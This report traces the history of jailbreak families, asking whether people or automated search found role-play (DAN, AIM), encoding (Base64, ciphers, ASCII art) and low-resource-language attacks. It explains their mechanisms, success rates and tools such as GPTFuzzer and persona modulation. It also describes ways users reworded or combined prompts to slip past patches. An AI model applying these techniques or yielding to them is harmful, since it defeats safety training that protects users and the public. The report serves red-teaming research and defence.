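# Which jailbreak families were found by people and which by automated search

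## What is a jailbreak family, and what does it mean to find one first?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for OpenAI's ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in November 2022, and researchers have since written programs that search for them. Many jailbreaks differ only in wording. A jailbreak family is a set of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness in the model, however they are worded.

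Who finds jailbreak families matters to anyone who has to defend a model. Developers practise red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. They can give that work to people or to automated search, a procedure that proposes inputs, scores them against a target model and keeps the better ones without a person choosing each step. If such a search mostly varies attacks that people thought of, a developer who relies on it will keep missing new kinds of attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) write that human testers often miss unnatural inputs that algorithms find, while some strategies that people discovered "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines". They say this in a review of earlier work and ran no experiment on it, so it still needs testing.

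### Tokens, safety training and refusals

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet. They commonly then train it further on human feedback, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate. They also compare answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the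 model to decline certain requests.

A refusal is a reply like any other, usually an apology and a reason, that training has made likely after certain requests. The model still has what it learned in pre-training, and a jailbreak is a way to access it.

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often use one name for both. It is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source that has no authority to give them, such as a web page the model reads on a user's behalf. The user is often the victim, and the model might properly follow the same instruction if it came from someone entitled to give it. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, defined prompt injection by the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt, in a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the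 safety filters built into the model itself. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, he made the same complaint about an earlier NIST taxonomy, which classed jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. The taxonomy's 2025 edition instead classes them as a type of "direct prompting attack". The two attacks can occur together, since text injected through a web page may contain a jailbreak.

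### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attempts on which a stated judge scores the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that checks for certain phrases, or another language model. In *Jailbroken*, one of the earliest systematic studies, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) labelled replies by hand and counted a success whenever the model gave an on-topic answer to the forbidden request. They did not score whether the answer was correct, so a success means only that the model failed to refuse.

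The rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability p. All N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about an 18% chance of working at least once in 20 tries, and about a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts show a similar pattern. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges built around language models. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took up.

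The formula is too simple for a whole set of requests, because p varies between them. In the same data, it ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. If half the requests have p = 2% and the other half cannot succeed at all, the average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries succeed on about 43% of the requests instead of the 63% the formula gives, and more tries can never raise that above half. Tries may also not be independent. If the software always picks the most probable token, resending the same prompt gains the attacker almost nothing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, varied the randomness of that choice on 100 harmful requests. The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the spread of success probabilities across requests changed a great deal, so two setups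 with the same one-try rate can have different success rates after many tries.

They also complain more broadly that published comparisons often compare unlike quantities, such as one method's single try and another's best of many. Panfilov and colleagues count a success if any of up to 25 attempts works. Wei and colleagues also report an "adaptive" rate, which counts a request as broken if any of 28 different attacks breaks it. Judge errors can also inflate success rates. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, the formula gives a useless attack a 63% success rate after 100 tries.

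It also matters whether the attacker may adjust to the defence. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 published defences. A fixed set of attacks got through one of these defences, Spotlighting, 28% of the time, while automated attacks that could revise themselves got through 99% of the time. None of these numbers directly measures originality, because a program that sends ten thousand variants of an old trick can easily score higher than the person who invented it.

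### Two weaknesses behind most jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways, and they used this idea to explain attacks and to build them.

Some jailbreaks exploit what researchers have called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and then answers the request because a refusal would be very unlikely text after such an opening. On 32 harmful requests, this worked against GPT-4 22% of the time, compared with 3% for the bare requests. Replacing the agreement with a plain greeting lowered the rate to 6%, which is decent evidence that the attack depends on the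 opening words. A related attack, which forbids the phrases that refusals usually contain, worked 25% of the time, but never when its rules were reversed.

The other is mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model's abilities do. The paper's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 in pre-training to follow encoded instructions, but its safety training probably included few or none. An attack that encoded the request and demanded an encoded answer worked on 34% of requests. The same attack worked no better than asking directly on the older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand the encoded text.

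Both explanations are inferences from behaviour, made without access to the models' weights or training data. Later work still uses the scheme. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by the domains of language that each stage of training covers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it. NIST also uses it, but lists the two weaknesses under "manual methods", beside separate headings for optimization-based attacks and for attacks by language models. This can cause confusion, because the headings sort attacks by how they were produced, while the weaknesses are reasons that attacks work. An attack produced by a machine can exploit a weakness that people already knew about.

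### A new family or a new wording?

A jailbreak family should be narrower than a general weakness such as "competing objectives" and broader than a single prompt. If competing objectives were one family, almost nothing discovered since 2023 would count as new. If every distinct prompt were a family, a program that swaps synonyms could quickly discover thousands. A useful description of a family should name the weakness specifically enough to predict which other inputs will work and what training would stop them. Renaming the character in a role-play prompt such as DAN ("Do Anything Now") exploits the same weakness, so it produces a new wording and not a new family. Hiding the request in a cipher belongs to a different family because it exploits a different weakness and needs different training to stop it.

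There is some evidence that families at this level reflect real differences between attacks, since training a model against one family can leave it vulnerable to others. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, worked on 75% of the 32 requests against GPT-4 but on none against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. A combination of prefix injection, encoding and several other simple attacks still worked on 81% of the requests against the same Claude model.

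How broadly a family is defined can still decide who gets credit for finding it. Wei and colleagues asked language models to devise their own ways of obscuring a request. Claude produced Base64, and GPT-4 produced leetspeak in Spanish (leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols). If the family is "any disguise that the model can read and safety training did not cover", both models produced members of a family that people had already found. GPT-4 arguably originated a family, though, if each disguise counts as its own. The broader definition seems to explain these cases better, because both disguises exploit the same gap and moving between them took no new idea. But a reader who cares about which string a filter must catch could reasonably prefer the narrower one.

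Combinations of techniques raise a similar difficulty. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together, because safety training didn't cover the combination. To call a combination of known techniques a new family, one would need to show that it exploits a weakness that none of them exploits alone.

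### Four questions about where an attack came from

"A person found it" and "a search found it" are both too blunt for most real cases. The credit divides along four questions.

1. Who had the hypothesis? Somebody may have guessed the weakness beforehand and built the search to exploit it, or the weakness may have been a surprise.
2. What was searched over? A program that can only change tokens at the end of a request cannot come back with a conversation in several turns. The choice of search space already rules most families out.
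3. What seeds did the search receive? Seeds are the human-made material given to it at the start, such as example jailbreaks, named strategies or earlier algorithms.
4. Who recognised the result as a pattern? A search returns inputs with scores attached. It takes a further step to see that forty of them share a weakness and to say which.

For the self-made disguises, it is fairly clear that the models supplied only the particular disguise and people supplied the rest. Wei and colleagues hypothesized that obscured text would slip past safety training, and the seed was the instruction to obscure the request. The models then searched, loosely speaking, over disguises they could produce. Wei and colleagues noticed that one answer was Base64 and the other leetspeak.

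How much a machine did unattended is a separate matter, and it varies by degree. With the least automation, a person types a prompt, reads the reply and tries again. A script can send the prompts while the person still writes every one. A language model can also handle a single step. In another attack by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive phrases in a request, and a fixed procedure then disguised them. With more automation, an attacker model (a language model prompted or trained to write attacks on another model) writes whole prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and the attacker uses the scores to revise. In the such loops that Panfilov and colleagues survey, the attacker works from a prompt containing examples that people curated. A developer can instead train the attacker, with the judge's verdict as its reward. Attacker-model methods can be black-box, needing only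 the target's replies.

Optimization over tokens uses no attacker model. An algorithm changes the input to raise a numerical score, sometimes with white-box access to the target's weights and gradients. This kind of search produced adversarial suffixes, the often unreadable strings that it appends to a request. In the most automated approach, an AI agent proposes changes to the search algorithm itself.

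A highly automated attack can still rest on an idea that a person had. According to NIST, Crescendo, an attack that approaches a forbidden subject over several innocent-looking turns, was manual at first, and another language model later took over writing the prompts. The automated version ranks several grades higher for automation but uses the same idea. For the same reason, the figures from Crucible, the platform that Mulla and colleagues studied, are weak evidence of who discovered an attack. Attempts with some automation solved 69.5% of challenges, against 47.6% for manual ones. The researchers told the two apart largely by traffic, counting more than 40 queries in a minute as automated, and had language models review doubtful sessions. Neither method shows whether the person or the program thought of the trick. Users also chose whether to automate, and those who can write a script may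 be better at solving the challenges anyway.

### Why "first" means the first public record

People dispute who discovered prompt injection, and publication dates do little to settle the question. Riley Goodside posted examples on 11 September 2022, which Willison recorded the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence but instead followed an instruction in the sentence to write something else. Eleven days after Goodside's post, the company Preamble published *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), which says Preamble had privately reported the same flaw to OpenAI on 3 May. Jon Cefalu of Preamble then claimed the discovery in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives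 the same order of events.

If Preamble's account is right, Cefalu was four months ahead of Goodside, but nothing about his finding was public during that time. His email to OpenAI, which he later disclosed, doesn't prove that nobody preceded him.

Jailbreaks leave an even patchier record. Wei and colleagues describe many of them as "discovered and shared in a decentralized manner", which means chat groups, deleted posts and undated screenshots. Researchers also withhold details deliberately. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings before publication and left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper. Laboratories may find a weakness in internal testing, train against it and never mention it. These gaps could hide discoveries by people or by automated search, and there is no obvious way to tell which they hide more of. So a dated public source supports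 only a claim of "first public record".

Publishing a jailbreak family also makes it harder to tell whether a later search found it independently. Independent rediscovery, where a search arrives at a known family without having been given it, would be good evidence that searches can originate families. But language models train on text from the internet, where people discuss jailbreaks at length. Wei and colleagues write that Claude "rediscovered" Base64. Perhaps it did, but outsiders cannot check whether Claude's training data already contained an explanation of the trick.

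## Who found role-play jailbreaks?

In a role-play jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character who would answer a forbidden request. The best-known example is DAN, which a college student posted to Reddit about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers at Anthropic had described the idea of role-play jailbreaks in print a few months earlier, and ChatGPT users were posting versions on the day of the release. Automated methods for producing role-play prompts came later, and two early ones, GPTFuzzer and persona modulation, relied on prompts that people wrote.

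### Role play before ChatGPT

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 US crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's chatbots say harmful things in open-ended conversations. The researchers report that the resulting collection of 38,961 attacks contains no role-play attacks. They found those themselves while informally testing a model trained on human feedback. When they asked it to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering a "4chan mode" named after the message board, it produced the sort of offensive text that people post there.

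This public record is older than ChatGPT, but it is only one paragraph in the discussion of the study's limitations. Asking a chatbot to pretend is also so simple that somebody had probably tried it before then.

It is a little surprising that the workers didn't find it in almost 39,000 attempts. Ganguli and colleagues don't explain why, but their description of the workers suggests some reasons. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some saved time by filling in the same template with different words. So a large number of human attempts can have very little variety, though people more often make this complaint about automated search.

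Automated red-teaming also existed by then. Ganguli and colleagues mention earlier work that used a language model to generate attacks, starting from a dataset of human conversations. They list harmful outputs that this work uncovered, such as leaked private data and offensive remarks about groups of people, but they don't mention a role-play attack.

### From release day to DAN

Users found several working jailbreaks by the end of ChatGPT's first day, and the blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected them. Some users put the request inside a story or a poem. Others asked ChatGPT to play a role, or told it that it was in a "filter improvement mode" in which it should answer forbidden questions. On 4 December, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) already treated asking ChatGPT for ideas for crimes as a game.

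One of the release-day examples may include a role-play jailbreak written by a machine. A user asked a language model for templates that would get past a model's safeguards, and the text that follows suggests having the model play an evil character. The blog post runs the prompt and the answer together, so it is unclear who wrote which template. Users were also posting the same trick that day. Even if the model wrote the suggestion, it did so because a person had asked for ways around the safeguards.

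The person who wrote DAN, under the name walkerspider, also started from what other people had posted. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that he told Business Insider he had the idea while scrolling through the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where many users were making "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted his version to be neutral, and he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (Washington Post, 2023) gives his first name as Walker and his age as 22, and adds that he drew on posts in which users made ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or talk like a teenage "mean girl".

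Walker contributed a character with no particular personality except that it ignored ChatGPT's rules. The prompt also told ChatGPT never to say that it couldn't do something, and included a phrase for returning it to character if it slipped. If example jailbreaks given to a program count as seeds, then the forum posts Walker worked from count as seeds too.

The date of the post is fairly certain. Kotaku, a games site, reproduced a DAN reply that gives the date as 14 December 2022. A chatbot's reply is poor evidence of the date, but Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) puts the breakthrough on 15 December.

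### Why a character gets past a refusal

Role play works through competing objectives. A request to play a character is usually harmless, so the model follows it. Once the model starts speaking as the character, a refusal would break character, so it becomes a less likely continuation. DAN strengthens this effect because its character never refuses. Ganguli and colleagues gave a similar explanation before DAN existed, writing that role-play attacks exploit the model's helpfulness.

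Developers could train a model to refuse all role play, but that would block a use many people value. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, compared the meanings of jailbreak prompts and ordinary prompts that people had shared online. Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask ChatGPT to play a character. It would therefore be hard to separate the two with a filter based on a prompt's general meaning.

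### How users varied the idea

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that DAN no longer worked and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. According to The Washington Post, users noticed at one point that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, by the Reddit user SessionGloomy, therefore added a game in which ChatGPT lost tokens whenever it broke character and would "cease to exist" when it ran out. The threat was empty, but users reported that it worked. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT was producing a plausible response to a death threat, which is to act afraid and comply. By 7 February 2023 users had reached version 6.0, according to a Kotaku report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*.

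Early in 2023, Alex Albert, a computer science student, started a website for sharing jailbreaks called Jailbreak Chat, which Metz (2023) describes in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own. Visitors submitted more, tried each other's and voted on how well they worked. This is much like an automated search, except that people wrote the variants and scored them by voting. One prompt on the site asked ChatGPT to play an evil confidant. By April 2023 it worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which was then new, but a visitor had sent Albert another prompt that cast the model as a translator and did work on GPT-4.

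To measure how far this sharing had spread, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. To check the labels, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Nearly 79% of these accounts shared only one, while 28 accounts kept producing them for more than 100 days.

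The researchers then grouped the 1,405 prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This gave 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more members. DAN and its close variants formed the earliest of these large groups. In other large groups, users told ChatGPT that it was in a "developer mode", set the conversation in a fictional world, or had a second character contradict the first.

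The 131 groups are based on edit distance, which measures wording, so they shouldn't be counted as 131 jailbreak families. Two prompts with different characters and no sentence in common would be put in different groups even if they exploited the same weakness. The collection's dates can also be later than a jailbreak's first appearance. Its first DAN-type prompt is from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after Walker's post, probably because the prompts taken from the forum where he posted begin only in February.

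For their main test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large groups. They paired each prompt with 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and repeated each pairing five times, which makes 107,250 samples. They ran these on six models and counted a reply as a success if it answered the question. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. The results for GPT-4 were almost identical.

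The baseline for these averages is 41%, the share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered without a jailbreak. Some restricted areas were quite mild, and the model answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying without one. The jailbreaks' effect is clearer for illegal activity, where the success rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with an average jailbreak and 100% with the best one.

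People also came up with the ideas for two attacks that need no character. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues applied persuasion techniques from social science to harmful requests. Crescendo, a gradual attack over several turns, dates from the same year. Both probably belong outside the role-play family, because a model that had learned to refuse sinister roles might still answer a request that came with a good argument or arrived in small steps.

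### GPTFuzzer: changing prompts that people wrote

Some researchers studied how people write jailbreaks and then tried to automate the work. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), for example, studied 92 people with varied expertise and used the findings to build a prototype that generates jailbreak prompts. GPTFuzzer, an earlier system, started from jailbreak prompts that people had already written.

Programmers have long tested software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this to jailbreaks. It started with 77 templates that people had written and shared online, each with a gap for any harmful question. The system picks a template and has ChatGPT write a new scenario in the same style, merge the template with another, add text at the beginning, shorten it or rephrase it. The system then inserts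 a question, sends the result to the target model and has a small language model judge the reply. If the new template succeeds, it joins the pool of templates and can be altered later.

Much of the system's skill lies in choosing which template to alter next. A standard rule from the study of search algorithms gives each template the score

r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is its average success so far, n is how often the system has picked it, N is the total number of rounds and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have done well, and the second favours those that the system has rarely tried. Yu and colleagues found that this rule still concentrated too heavily on the descendants of a few templates. They arranged the templates in a family tree, sometimes stopped at an older template instead of its newest descendant, and gave smaller rewards to long lines of descent.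 Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fairly resistant model from Meta, the best template then worked on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% under the standard rule and 37% when the system chose at random.

The best human template worked on only 20% of the same questions. The five best human templates together covered 47%, and the five best from GPTFuzzer covered 87%. Part of this gap must come from the number of tries. GPTFuzzer was allowed 50,000 queries, enough for about 500 new templates, and the researchers compared the best of these with the best of 77 human ones. They also used the same questions to choose the best templates and to measure them.

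A second experiment partly addresses this worry. Yu and colleagues developed templates against three models, then tried the best five on 100 new questions and on models not used in the search. More than 60% of the questions succeeded against GPT-4 with at least one of the five templates, and more than 90% succeeded against Claude 2. GPTFuzzer did better than the human templates on every model tested. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite the best human template five times, with no feedback on what worked, and the rewrites did about as well as the human templates. GPTFuzzer's advantage therefore seems to have come from keeping what worked and building on it.

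In one test, GPTFuzzer started with only 47 human-written templates, all of which had failed on every question against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best template it produced worked on 53% of the questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates still contained basic jailbreak techniques, and that the model may have been trained against their exact wording. If so, GPTFuzzer made old human attacks work again without adding a new technique.

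People supplied nearly everything else in the search. They chose the five kinds of alteration and labelled 7,700 replies to train the judge. They also left out templates that needed adapting to each question and compressed multi-turn templates into a single turn, so the system could not have returned a gradual attack like Crescendo. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their templates show limited innovation and often share expressions or structures. They call finding new attack patterns this way a "formidable challenge".

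### Persona modulation: having a model invent the characters

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) automated more of the writing in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They started with the idea that a model will answer a harmful request more readily if it plays a character suited to that request, such as a propagandist, who has a reason to write disinformation. Finding such a character by hand and getting a model to play it took them between one and four hours.

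To automate this, they wrote a list of 43 categories of harmful content and one prompt that made GPT-4 act as a research assistant. For each category, GPT-4 wrote a request, invented five characters who would be willing to answer it, and wrote three prompts for each character. The researchers sent every prompt to the target three times, giving 45 replies per category and 1,935 in all.

Compared with sending the requests alone, role-play prompts raised the share of harmful replies from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on Vicuna-33B, an openly available model. These rates are per reply, so they aren't inflated by counting the best of many tries. They may be too low, because GPT-4 also judged the replies, and it missed about a third of the harmful ones among 300 that the researchers checked by hand.

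Persona modulation is automated writing more than automated search, as this report uses the terms. GPT-4 received no feedback on how the target responded to a prompt, and nothing in the procedure kept the successful characters and dropped the rest. People came up with the hypothesis that a fitting character would help, and GPT-4 wrote the particular characters. Automation also made the process much faster, with 45 replies taking less than ten minutes and costing less than $3.

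People could also improve on GPT-4's work, because it sometimes invented characters who had little to do with the request. Shah and colleagues report that when a person corrected its output at each stage and continued the conversation with the target model, they could get harmful answers to almost all of the requests, in 10 to 30 minutes each. They give examples but no success rate, so it is hard to say how much the person added.

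### Do these prompts still work?

The prompts that people shared online lost much of their effect during 2023. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The November version still answered about 41% of the questions asked without a jailbreak, so a typical jailbreak made an answer less likely. It also refused to do a simple sum when the question came inside one of these prompts, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself.

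Small changes of wording got around much of it. The most effective prompt worked 47.7% of the time on the November version. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best rate to 85.7%, and paraphrasing the prompts with a language model instead raised it to about 70%. Automation helps an attacker here because a program can produce such variants faster than anyone can block them. But the variants' success also means that OpenAI had mainly blocked known wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

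These success rates all come from models that were current in 2023, so they are a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026. The original DAN prompt very probably fails on those newer models, since developers have had years to train against it. A prompt with a new character might still work, although Claude v1.3's resistance to the role-play prompt AIM suggests that developers may be able to protect a model against more than a list of known prompts. To measure how far that protection extends, a researcher would have to test a current model on both old role-play prompts and ones written after its training.

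## Who found encoding and low-resource-language jailbreaks?

People came up with both encoding and low-resource-language jailbreaks. By March 2023, at least one user was getting past the refusals of Microsoft's Bing Chat by writing part of a prompt in another language, and users were discussing Base64 around the same time. Researchers measured both attacks later that year. In 2024, two automated methods, bijection learning and Best-of-N jailbreaking, produced large numbers of disguised requests, but people had chosen the kinds of disguise in advance.

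All of these attacks exploit mismatched generalization, the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covered.

### Where the Base64 jailbreak came from

ChatGPT's first users mostly disguised a request by changing the kind of text they asked for. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a blog post from 5 December 2022, tested tricks that users had found in the first week. These included asking for forbidden instructions as a rap, a poem or computer code, or in "UwU voice", a cutesy way of misspelling words. The post lists no encodings or foreign languages, but it is one person's collection, so somebody may already have tried them.

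One early use of Base64 against a chatbot was a prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) wanted to show that an attacker could hide injected instructions from defences by encoding them. They gave Bing Chat an attack in Base64 and told it only to decode the text, but to their surprise it also followed the decoded instructions. The paper first came out in February 2023 under a different title, and they may have added the Base64 test in a later version.

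Base64 also came up in replies to a Twitter thread about jailbreaking Bing Chat, which the AI researcher Jim Fan posted on 3 March (DrJimFan, 2023). Somebody asked whether Base64 would work. Another reply quoted a user who had sent Bing Chat a harmless riddle entirely in Base64 and received a correct answer. The surviving copy gives no dates for these replies, so they could be later than the thread. They show that people knew a chatbot could read Base64 and had thought of using it for a jailbreak, but nobody in the thread reports trying it on a forbidden request.

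Wei and colleagues published their tests of the Base64 jailbreak in July 2023. They credit other people for several related disguises. They cite a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for Morse code, and a Reddit post and an earlier security paper for splitting sensitive words into pieces. They credit nobody for Base64, and they cite the paper by Greshake and colleagues only for other points. They write that several of their 30 attacks had versions in public discussion, but they don't say which.

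So it is unclear whether they thought of the Base64 jailbreak independently or learned it from users. They were probably not the first to think of it, but may well have been the first to measure how well it worked on harmful requests.

### What makes Base64 work

Wei and colleagues also tested each part of the attack separately. Against GPT-4, the full attack succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the answer was encoded. Against Claude v1.3, the rates were 38%, 0% and 3%.

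Hiding the request was therefore not enough. A model processes its own answer as it generates it, and the researchers suggest that the opening of a readable answer helps trigger a refusal. Encoding the answer too removes this second point at which the model might refuse.

Other disguises failed because the models couldn't decode them. ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, worked on 16% of requests to GPT-4. Another 62% of GPT-4's replies were unclear, meaning they neither answered the request nor refused it. For Claude, 91% of replies were unclear.

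Base64 worked better when combined with other attacks. Against Claude, prefix injection worked on none of the requests, refusal suppression (which forbids the usual phrases of a refusal) on 16% and Base64 on 38%. All three in one prompt worked on 66%. Even with no overlap, the separate attacks would have covered only 54%, so some requests required the combination. A search that only recombines known attacks could therefore find prompts that work where each attack fails alone.

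A user also came up with the attack in which a model chooses how to disguise a prompt. Wei and colleagues credit it to *You can use GPT-4 to create prompt injections against GPT-4*, a 2023 forum post by WitchBOT, who had noticed that a jailbreak's overall structure seemed to matter most and asked GPT-4 to write more prompts of the same kind. In the researchers' version, Claude sometimes replaced letters with similar-looking ones from the Cherokee script.

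The disguises the models wrote themselves worked on 22% of requests against GPT-4 and 12% against Claude, less often than Base64. But the models made only one attempt at each disguise, and a search that kept the best of many attempts might have done better.

### Ciphers and ASCII art

Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, extended the idea to ciphers. Their system, CipherChat, tells the model that it is an expert in a cipher, shows it some examples and sends the request in that cipher. The researchers tried Morse code, the Caesar cipher (which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places) and several standard ways of representing characters as numbers. Users can add other ciphers.

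The attack's success may depend less on the cipher than on the rest of the prompt. Replacing the prompt's examples of unsafe exchanges with safe ones lowered the rate of unsafe replies. Yuan and colleagues also tested SelfCipher, which tells the model that it knows a secret code but gives the examples in ordinary language. SelfCipher did better than the real ciphers in most of their tests. Since it hides nothing, it is arguably closer to role play than to Base64.

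SelfCipher also worked on more models. Besides ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers tried an older OpenAI model, Claude 2, Falcon-Chat and three sizes of Llama 2. All of these other models could hold a conversation under SelfCipher. Only Claude 2 could do so with characters written as ASCII codes, and none could with the Caesar cipher.

*ArtPrompt* (2024) instead draws words as ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters). The researchers observed that models are bad at recognising words drawn this way, so a drawn word is less likely to trigger a refusal. They also observed that a model can often guess the word from the rest of the sentence. The attack therefore masks the word most likely to cause a refusal, has a program draw it, and puts the drawing back into the request. Unlike Base64, which works best on a model that decodes it fluently, this attack needs a model that struggles to recognise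 the drawing but can guess the word from context.

People kept finding encodings that worked. In June 2024, the software organisation Mozilla launched 0Din, a programme that pays for reports of AI vulnerabilities. 0Din's manager, Marco Figueroa, later disclosed a jailbreak of ChatGPT that used hexadecimal, another standard way of writing data. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak* reports that it led ChatGPT to write code for exploiting software. The trick was much the same as in the Base64 results from more than a year earlier.

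### Translating requests into other languages

Fan's thread was mainly about languages. He had a prompt that asked Bing Chat to answer every question twice, once as itself and once as a character without rules. The prompt no longer worked in English. When Fan translated its instructions into Mandarin and left the question in English, it worked almost every time. Spanish and French also worked on his example, but Japanese consistently failed. He made the Spanish version with Google Translate.

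Fan suspected that developers collected human feedback mostly in English, so refusals carried over poorly to other languages. He suggested translating every prompt into English before a filter decides whether to reject it. He posted the main idea and a plausible explanation seven months before researchers published results on it, but he gave no success rates, and his languages all had plenty of text online. In July, Wei and colleagues listed translation as a possible disguise but did not test it.

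Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested translation without any other jailbreak text. They focused mainly on low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and judged them by hand.

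| Resource level | Languages | Average success of one language | Success with any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani | 35% | 79% |
| Middle | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew | 8% | 22% |
| High | Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi | 3% | 11% |
| English, untranslated | English | 1% | not applicable |

The paper's main result is a 79% success rate, which counts a request as a success if any of four low-resource languages worked. Individual languages had lower rates, from 53% for Zulu down to 16% for Guarani. If success in each language had been independent of the others, the combined rate would have been 84%. The actual rate is close to that, so the languages often succeeded on different requests, and an attacker gains a lot by trying several.

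The attack often failed because GPT-4 misunderstood the request. About two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. GPT-4 sometimes translated the request instead of answering it, and once took a hacking "script" to mean a play. The role-play prompt AIM worked on 56% of the same requests in English and drew more detailed answers than the translated requests did.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues reported similar findings the same month in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They first translated 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages with Google Translate and sent them to ChatGPT. The share of unsafe replies rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. The prompts came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and people had written them to get past safeguards, which may explain the high rates.

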